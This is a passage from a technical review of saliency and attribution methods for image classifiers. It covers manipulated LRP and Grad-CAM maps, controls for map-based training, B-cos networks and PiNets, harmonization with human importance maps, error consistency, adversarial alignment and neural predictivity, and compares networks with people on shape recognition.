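The main experiments altered the LRP or Grad-CAM maps of 24 networks, and each network's accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points. Some of the altered networks highlighted the frame of every picture. Others swapped the maps for two objects, so the map for "African elephant" highlighted a fire engine in the same image. With LRP maps, the swap worked on about 95% of the test images for VGG19 but on none for DenseNet121. Changing a network's LRP maps often changed its Grad-CAM maps as well, so agreement between two attribution methods is weak evidence that either is right.

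The maps could have changed because the networks had begun to use different regions. Heo, Joo and Moon tested this on DenseNet121 by altering regions of 10,000 images in the order given by the original network's maps. The outputs of the original and fine-tuned networks fell almost identically. Altering regions in the order given by the new maps lowered the outputs less than altering them in a random order. Altered images can confuse a network, but both networks received the same ones, so the results are good evidence that the fine-tuned network still relied on much the same regions.

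Their other example is a classifier that predicts income from personal data. Its LRP map gave high importance to race and sex. They trained the classifier so that the map gave both low importance, and its accuracy stayed about the same. They present this as a way for a developer to conceal bias from a regulator. But a developer who wanted to remove the bias might use the same kind of penalty, and would also see a better map and similar accuracy. To find out whether the training had removed the bias or only hidden it, a regulator could change the race and sex in the records and compare the predictions.

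Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues but could still be manipulated, and adversarial training didn't protect a network either. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. By the time VGG19's SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly wrong, its top-five accuracy had fallen by around 10%. SmoothGrad averages gradients over many noisy copies of an image, so it is harder to mislead by changing the gradients at a single point, though it wouldn't expose every case. For example, if a watermark's effect saturates at half strength, noise of 20% takes the watermark below that level in only about 0.6% of the copies, so its average gradient is only about 0.025.

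### Checks that don't depend on the map

These networks show that a map can change while the decision stays the same, but they were trained to do that. For a network trained without that aim, researchers have to check in each case whether the decision changed and, if so, whether the marked regions or human maps caused the change.

HINT trained a network for visual question answering to rank image regions as people do, and the network's accuracy rose on a test where guessing from the question works badly. That gain alone doesn't show that people's choice of regions helped. Any extra loss term that makes guessing from the question harder might raise accuracy on this test, even if it pointed the network to the wrong regions. A fair control would use the same loss with randomly chosen regions. If accuracy rose just as much, the network's decisions would have changed, but people's choice of regions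 wouldn't be the reason.

Three checks cover most cases:

- **Shuffled maps.** Repeat the training with each human map assigned to the wrong photograph, as Knights did when tuning attention on mouse movements, and discount any benefit that remains.
- **Removing the cue.** Take the watermark out of test images and compare the probabilities with and without it. In the four-region example, the probability of "dog" falls from 0.88 to 0.50 for both classifiers that hide the watermark and stays at 0.50 for the one that has lost it.
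- **Reversing the cue.** Test the network on images where the cue predicts the wrong category, such as cats with watermarks and dogs without.

Tests that remove the cue should also try removing only part of it, because a penalty may have left the score flat when the cue is at full strength but steep when it is weaker. With the saturated watermark, fading the mark to 60% of its strength doesn't change the score, but fading it to 20% lowers the score by 1.2 points. The tests should also measure probabilities or accuracy. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend this for pixel-removal tests, because a change in one class score may come from a shift that all the scores share.

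Reversing a cue is more informative than making it random. If a classifier does no better than guessing when the cue is random, it may be following the cue or it may have learned nothing. When the cue is reversed, a classifier that follows it does worse than guessing. In Rieger and colleagues' test with reversed digit colours, the ordinary network did far worse than guessing, which showed that it was following colour.

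Checking a harmonized network is harder because the training images have no planted cue to remove or reverse. Researchers would have to hide the snouts, ears and backgrounds in new photographs, one at a time and together, and measure how much the probability of the correct category falls. If training changed the decision, hiding the snout should lower that probability more than it does in an ordinary network with the same training settings, and more than in a network harmonized with shuffled maps. A larger drop could also mean that the network can no longer fall back on the ears when the snout is hidden, so researchers need to hide both together as well.

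A model's map can also improve without a matching improvement on new data. When Selvaraju and colleagues trained a captioning network on object outlines, its maps moved toward the outlines but its captions barely improved. We can't tell from that result whether the network began to use the objects more, because it might have done so without writing better captions. An accuracy test can show whether reliance changed only if the old strategy lowers accuracy on the test images.

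### Networks with built-in attribution

Another response is to build a network whose attribution map is part of the calculation, so that the map can't change without affecting the score. In a B-cos network, each layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input. For a given image x, the layers combine into a single matrix W(x), and the network's output is W(x)·x. Multiplying each pixel value by its weight in W(x) gives the attribution map, and the values in the map add up to the score.

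*ALign Once to Explain* converts existing vision transformers into B-cos networks by training each new network to reproduce the original's features. The converted networks are nearly as accurate as the originals. With a linear classifier on top, DINOv3, a transformer trained without labels, reached 84.36% accuracy on ImageNet. The converted version reached 84.04%, compared with 73.64% for an earlier conversion method.

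To test the maps, the paper combined photographs of four categories in a 2 by 2 grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for each category fell in that category's quarter. A map that spread attribution evenly would score 25%. The built-in maps of the converted DINOv3 scored 82.69%, while on the original network a version of LRP scored 62.02% and integrated gradients scored 36.24%. Integrated gradients also scored much higher on the converted network than on the original, which suggests that the conversion changed how the network processes images and didn't just add a better map.

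The evidence on faithfulness is less clear. When the paper blacked out the highest-ranked blocks of each image, the converted networks lost confidence faster than the originals did when LRP or integrated gradients ranked the blocks. But these are different networks, and one may be more sensitive to black blocks. For SigLIP2, a vision-language model, LIME maps of the original network did best. In a separate study with DINOv3, 41 people compared pairs of maps and chose the one that better helped them understand the prediction. LIME came last, and people preferred the built-in maps to it in an estimated 85.3% of comparisons. The two results come from different networks, but they fit the earlier evidence that people's preferences are a poor test of faithfulness.

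A converted network's map also explains only that network. The original network has nearly the same accuracy and similar features, but it may rely on different pixels.

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, want a closer connection between map and prediction. They require a network to produce its attributions before the prediction and to combine them with understandable features in one simple step. In their PiNets (pointwise-interpretable networks), the last step is

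score = a + Σ_i π_i(x)·z_i,

where a is a constant, z_i is a feature such as a pixel value, and π_i(x) is a coefficient that a neural network computes from the whole image. In effect, the network looks at the image once to choose the coefficients and a second time to apply them. Lobet and Chiaromonte argue that B-cos networks fall short of this standard because they multiply by the image in the first layer, and the simple formula appears only after someone combines all the later layers. They report that PiNets located objects about as well as Grad-CAM without losing accuracy.

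In a PiNet, the map can't be altered after the fact, but a spurious cue can still affect the coefficients. Suppose the dog score is

f = (3 + 2·watermark)·snout,

where the snout's coefficient is 3 + 2·watermark and the watermark's own coefficient is 0. With both present, the score is 5 and the map gives all 5 points to the snout. Removing the watermark lowers the score to 3. The same function could also be written as 3·snout + (2·snout)·watermark, which gives the watermark 2 points. Both maps describe exactly how their version of the network calculates the score, but a training penalty on the watermark's attribution would favour the version that hides it.

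Coefficients computed from the whole image can depend on its context, so Lobet and Chiaromonte make robustness to context a separate requirement. To test it, they filter the image through its own map, run the network again, and check whether the explanation changes. In this example, the watermark has a value of 0 in the map, so filtering removes it, and the snout's coefficient falls from 5 to 3.

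## Whether tuned models decide more like people

Training can change a network's decisions without making them more human. A classifier that stops using a watermark may start using the texture of the grass, for example. Even a network that relies on the same snout as people do may need to see more of it before it answers "dog". Apart from matching maps, a network can be "human-like" in at least four ways:

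- Its accuracy rises at the same rate as people's when more of an object becomes visible.
- It misclassifies the same images as people.
- The same changes to an image mislead it, and changes that people ignore don't.
- The activity of its units predicts the activity of neurons in the brain.

Models that use the same features as people don't have to make decisions more like people's. Linsley, Feng and Serre note that as networks became more accurate, their patterns of errors grew more like people's, even though their attribution maps agreed less with human ones.

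### Recognising animals from partial images

Fel and colleagues tested how networks and people turn partial evidence into a decision. They recruited 199 people online and used 200 photographs from the Clicktionary game. Half showed animals, such as border collies and bald eagles, and half showed vehicles, such as school buses and speedboats. A trial had three steps:

1. A program turned the photograph grey and hid everything except a connected region around the pixel that Clicktionary players had found most important. The region contained between 1% and 100% of the important pixels and sat in the centre of a background of scrambled noise.
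2. The participant saw the result for 400 milliseconds.
3. The participant pressed one key for "animal" or another for "not an animal" within 550 milliseconds of the picture's appearance. (The paper's appendix gives the limit as 650.)

No one saw the same photograph twice, and the amount visible was chosen at random. The pooled answers gave a curve of people's accuracy against the share of important pixels visible. The networks classified the same masked images, and a network's answer counted as "animal" if the most probable of the 1,000 ImageNet categories was an animal.

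Among ordinary networks, the more accurate ones tended to follow the human curve less closely, and BagNet33, which had low accuracy, matched it best. The harmonized networks broke this pattern, even though the harmonizer's loss doesn't reward networks for classifying masked images as people do. The harmonized vision transformer in particular followed the human curve closely, while an ordinary vision transformer needed more of the object to reach the same relative accuracy.

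This is better evidence than a rise in map agreement because it comes from the networks' classifications. Hiding a watermark from a network's gradient map or shifting all its class scores wouldn't enable it to recognise an eagle from the bird's head. So harmonization probably changed how well the transformer can recognise objects from the parts people choose.

However, the test favours the skill harmonization encourages most directly. Training pulled the gradients toward animals' faces, and the masks showed the network mainly the parts players had marked, which are often faces. The masks also removed the background, so a network that had learned to use faces but still relied on backgrounds in complete photographs could do just as well.

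The task is also easy in some respects. There are only two answers, and a network that mistakes a collie for a wolf is still correct. All the vehicles have metal surfaces and none has fur, so a little texture may be enough. BagNet33's success also suggests this, because it adds up evidence from small patches and ignores how they fit together. A network can therefore follow the human curve in this experiment without using an object's overall shape.

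Fel and colleagues also normalised the curves, because people under time pressure made some errors even on complete photographs. Suppose people classify 90% of complete photographs and 72% of heavily masked ones correctly, while a network scores 100% and 80%. Dividing each masked score by the complete one gives 0.8 for both. This fairly compares how fast accuracy rises, but it hides the network's lower error rate.

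How well a network's maps agreed with people's only partly predicted how well it followed the human curve. Among the ordinary networks, the correlation was 0.51 when Fel and colleagues measured agreement with ClickMe maps. With Clicktionary maps, which had supplied the masks for this experiment, it was 0.21 and not statistically significant. Including the harmonized networks raised the correlations to 0.68 and 0.53. Fel and colleagues think this is because harmonization brought both the maps and the decisions closer to people's, but it also means much of the relationship depends on the harmonized networks.

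### Making the same mistakes

Two observers can have identical accuracy curves and still fail on different photographs. Error consistency tests for this by comparing how often they agree with how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected from unrelated errors is

c_exp = p₁·p₂ + (1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂).

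With c_obs for the share of images on which they do agree, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 if both observers fail on exactly the same images. Suppose that a person and a network are each right about 80 of 100 images and agree on 76:

| | Unrelated errors | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 68 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 8 |
| Only the person right | 16 | 12 |
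| Only the network right | 16 | 12 |
| **Agreement** | **68** | **76** |

The error consistency is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, where 0.76 is the observed agreement and 0.68 is the agreement expected by chance. With 200 images, the standard error would be about 0.09, so a small improvement from training would be hard to detect.

A difference in accuracy also limits κ. If the network is right 95% of the time and the person 80%, they would agree on 77% of images by chance. They can't agree on more than 85%, even if the person also fails on every image the network gets wrong, so κ can't exceed 0.35. κ can therefore fall just because training makes a network more accurate, as harmonization did for the vision transformer. The measure also ignores which wrong answer an observer gives, so a person who calls a cat a fox and a network that calls it a crossword puzzle count as agreeing.

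In MAPS, the same images were easy or difficult for more accurate networks as for people, but that comparison used each image's average accuracy. Predicting individual answers is a harder test. *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature* (Baker and Elder, 2022) used silhouettes of animals and altered versions that kept the local features but disrupted their arrangement. Technology Networks' *"Frankenstein" Shapes Reveal How AI Sees the World Differently*, a republished university press release on the study, reports that no network accurately predicted people's judgements from trial to trial, including networks whose training or architecture was meant to make them more like the brain. The study appeared before the harmonizer, so it did not test harmonized networks.

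Fel and colleagues didn't measure error consistency, although they collected the kind of data it needs. Researchers could compare which photographs people, the harmonized transformer and an ordinary transformer trained with the same settings each get right and wrong. Without that comparison, the matching curves show that the harmonized network gains accuracy at a human-like rate, but not that it tends to get the same pictures wrong as people do.

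### Adversarial attacks on harmonized networks

Adversarial attacks fool networks with small changes that people often can't see, so ordinary networks are not misled by the same things as people. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) asked whether harmonization reduces this difference. They tested 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a different category. For each photograph, a program followed the network's gradients for three steps to search for the smallest change that altered the network's answer.

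They measured perturbation tolerance, which is the average size of the change, and adversarial alignment, which is the rank correlation between the change and the ClickMe map for the photograph. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels.

More accurate networks tolerated larger changes, with a correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and tolerance. But the changes that fooled them aligned less with the parts people had marked, with a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and alignment. The most accurate network, a large vision transformer with 89.57% accuracy, had an alignment of −0.15, while a convolutional network with 78.98% accuracy had an alignment of 0.38.

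Linsley and colleagues also harmonized 14 networks from six architectures. Attacks on these networks matched the ClickMe maps better than attacks on any other network. In one example, the attack distorted a monkey's face and left the rest of the photograph almost untouched. The harmonized ResNet-50 had a tolerance of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for a ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks. However, the harmonized network's accuracy was 14% higher.

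The improvement in alignment is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attack follows the gradient and harmonization trains the gradient. Let m be the amount by which the dog score exceeds the cat score, and w the gradient of that difference. Near the image, the smallest change that makes the two scores equal is

δ = −m·w / ‖w‖²,

with a size of m/‖w‖. The change is therefore largest where the gradient is largest. The table shows this for two versions of the four-region classifier, assuming that the cat score is fixed at 2 points below the dog score:

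| | Original | 1.5·snout + 1.5·ears + tail |
|---|---|---|
| Change at the snout | 0 | −0.55 |
| Change at the ears | 0 | −0.55 |
| Change at the tail | −0.40 | −0.36 |
| Change at the watermark | −0.80 | 0 |
| Size of the whole change | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Rank correlation with the human weights | −0.95 | 0.95 |

The second classifier is the one whose gradients nearly satisfied the harmonizer's loss. The smallest attack that changes its decision falls mainly on the dog's head, and is slightly smaller than the one needed for the original classifier. If the second classifier also had the saturated watermark term, the smallest attack would still fall on the head, even though removing the watermark would lower the score by 2 points. Adversarial alignment can thus miss the same hidden cue that a gradient map misses. Using ClickMe maps for both training and testing makes the two measures even more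 alike.

The tolerance result is less circular. The harmonizer standardises each gradient map, so it doesn't directly reward smaller gradients, and a network could satisfy it without tolerating larger attacks. But a three-step search may miss smaller changes that a longer one would find, and saturation can flatten the gradient, making those changes harder to find.

Linsley and colleagues argue that an attack on a monkey's face should also make the monkey harder for people to recognise. This is plausible, but they tested it by comparing attacks with human maps, not by showing people the attacked images. A direct test would be to have people classify the images that fooled each network. If harmonization makes a network's errors more like people's, attacks on a harmonized network should cause people to make more errors than equally large attacks on an ordinary one.

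### Predicting neurons

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested harmonized networks on recordings from the inferotemporal cortex, where ordinary networks predict neural activity less well once they classify images accurately enough. The recordings came from an earlier study and covered 63 neurons in one monkey and 32 in another. Each monkey saw 14 photographs in varying positions, so that the neurons responded to each part in turn. The recordings therefore map which parts of a photograph activate the neurons.

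For each network, Linsley and colleagues fitted a weighted combination of units to the neurons' responses, leaving out one image at a time. They predicted the responses to parts of the missing image and calculated the rank correlation between the predicted and recorded responses. To get the final score, they divided this correlation by an estimate of the highest value possible given the noise in the recordings. They repeated this for every layer and kept the layer with the best score.

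They compared six harmonized networks with 135 others. The harmonized networks predicted the neurons significantly better than the best of the others at all three recording sites:

| Recording site | Average t statistic | p |
|---|---|---|
| Monkey 1, middle lateral area | 5.30 | below 0.01 |
| Monkey 1, posterior lateral area | 6.11 | below 0.001 |
| Monkey 2, middle lateral area | 6.89 | below 0.001 |

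The harmonizer's training did not use neural recordings, so this result is much more independent of that training than the attack result is. Linsley and colleagues estimate that the harmonized networks still explain only 50% to 60% of the variance in the neurons' activity.

The choice of neurons may have helped, because the electrodes were in regions that brain imaging had identified by their response to faces, and ClickMe players nearly always marked animals' faces. Training on those maps could make a network's units more sensitive to faces, and so more like these neurons, without making the network a better model of object recognition in general. An analysis of two ResNet-50 networks fits this explanation. The harmonized network predicted the neurons' responses mostly from parts of faces, arms and heads, while the ordinary network's most important features included background and simple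 edges.

Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that face-selective neurons could bias the results. They reply that the neurons also respond to other objects, and that ordinary networks show the same decline on three sets of recordings from object-selective neurons. Those recordings are further evidence of the decline, but they don't show that harmonization would reverse it for those neurons. Testing the harmonized networks on them would help answer that, especially since the existing result comes from only 28 photographs and two animals.

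The harmonized networks were also far from the most accurate available, with ImageNet accuracies from 69% to 79%. That range includes a vision transformer that Linsley and colleagues harmonized but didn't list among the six networks in the neural comparison. The experiment shows that moderately accurate networks can predict these neurons better than before, but not that the most accurate networks can.

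Predicting brain activity well doesn't show how similar a network is to a brain. The fitting step can pick out a useful combination of units and ignore the rest. It also uses whichever layer predicts best, which may not be close to the final decision. In *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), a York University press release about a newer study, the researchers question whether networks that predict brain activity work like a primate brain.

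Thomas Serre's group, which created ClickMe and the harmonizer, also produced the animal-detection, attack and neural results. The three experiments are different enough to support one another, but they use the same human maps and very similar training recipes. Replication by another laboratory, with different maps and neurons, would make the case much stronger.

### Adversarial training

Human maps aren't the only way to make gradients look more like objects. Adversarial training attacks the images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly anyway. If an attacker may change each pixel by up to ε, the loss on the attacked image is approximately

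loss(x) + ε · Σ_i |∂loss/∂x_i|.

The second term works like a penalty on the input gradient, but it applies to the whole image and needs no marks.

This discourages a network from relying on faint cues. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that two cues each add 2 points to the dog score, in proportion to how much they change the pixels. A watermark changes each of its pixels by 0.4, and a faint texture changes each by 0.01. The gradients must then sum to 2/0.4 = 5 over the watermark's pixels and 2/0.01 = 200 over the texture's. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.005 can remove only 0.025 points from the watermark's effect but 1 point from the texture's.

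Features with strong contrast, such as eyes, ears and outlines, therefore survive adversarial training better than faint patterns do. This may be why an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had the highest map agreement among the ordinary networks that Linsley, Feng and Serre examined. But a clear watermark also has strong contrast, so it can survive too. Adversarial training uses no information about which visible features people use, so it can't replace marks or maps when the spurious cue is easy to see.

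Adversarial training made ResNet-50 more tolerant of attacks than harmonization did, but it helped less on two other measures. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained networks changed the background at least as much as the object. In the study of neurons, Linsley and colleagues found that adversarial training didn't help networks avoid the trade-off between accuracy and predicting neural responses, so high map agreement doesn't guarantee better predictions of the brain.

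### Training on similarity judgements

Another approach trains a network on which pictures people find similar, without asking which parts they use. MPI CBS's *When AI "thinks" like us* (2025), a press release from a Max Planck institute, describes AligNet, a method by Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues. It has three stages:

1. Train a "teacher" model to imitate people's judgements of how similar images are.
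2. Use the teacher to generate similarity judgements for a large set of images.
3. Fine-tune other vision models on those judgements.

The teacher can supply far more judgements for training than people could. To test the tuned models, the researchers collected new judgements from about 500 people, ranging from broad distinctions between kinds of things to fine ones within a category. On the broad distinctions, the models' agreement with people improved by up to 93.5% in relative terms. A rise from 0.40 to 0.77 would be an improvement of about that size. The tuned models also improved on several other vision tasks, by 25% to 150% in relative terms.

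This is good evidence that the models came to group things more as people do. AligNet also takes far less compute than harmonization, because it fine-tunes an existing model instead of training a new one. However, similarity judgements do little to restrict which pixels a model uses. A model could learn that dogs are more like cats than like trucks and still recognise many of the dogs by a watermark. AligNet and harmonization therefore address different parts of the problem, and improving a model's similarity judgements may not make it use the snout.

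### Silhouettes, textures and small crosses

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a difficult test of both approaches in *iScience* in September 2026. According to the Swiss news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (cash.ch), they compared people with more than 200 networks on 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some images were black silhouettes. Others showed a texture such as fur without an outline, or many small copies of objects filling the picture, which preserved the details but destroyed the overall shape.

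None of the networks reproduced the human pattern across all conditions. When only the silhouette was available, the networks consistently did worse than people. Models trained on images and text had more human-like accuracy overall, but not when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue available.

In a second experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still name the objects easily, but most networks failed. The networks labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grids or chain mail, as Deutschlandfunk's *Menschen sind noch deutlich besser in Bilderkennung als KI-Programme* (2026) also reports. By contrast, according to Technology Networks, Baker and Elder's rearranged animals confuse people but not networks, because all the local features are still there.

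The two news reports describe the networks only as varied in design and training, so we can't tell from them whether any network was harmonized. The study contradicts the broad claim that modern image classifiers see as people do, but it can't count as a failed test of harmonization.

Harmonization may not solve the problem. A ClickMe map shows where people find evidence but not what they see there. If the map highlights a cat's head, a network can match it by using either the outline of the ears or the texture of the fur between them, since both are in nearly the same place. Filling the cat with crosses would destroy the evidence used by a network that relies on texture, but leave most of it intact for one that relies on the outline. The players also tended to mark faces and other small parts, while recognising a silhouette may require the whole outline.

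Other experiments with incomplete shapes suggest that the gap between people and networks is wide. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 people with 1,038 networks on fragmented pictures of objects from 12 categories. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, which describes the same line of work, reports that people remained highly accurate when the outlines were in many pieces, while most networks were close to guessing. The animal-detection experiment also used partial images, but it kept one connected region with its details intact. A network's accuracy can rise at the same rate as people's as that region grows, even if the network can't join scattered pieces of an outline.

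A network that classifies a few silhouettes correctly may still not use an object's overall shape. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues found that a convolutional network could classify some silhouettes but no outline drawings or glass figurines. They concluded that it used local pieces of shape without combining them into a whole. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) proposes that networks should learn to combine local texture with the arrangement of an object's parts, instead of choosing between shape and texture. A human importance map gives a network no direct information about that arrangement. Testing harmonized networks on silhouettes and cross-filled outlines, alongside ordinary networks trained with the same settings, would show whether they learn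 any of it indirectly.
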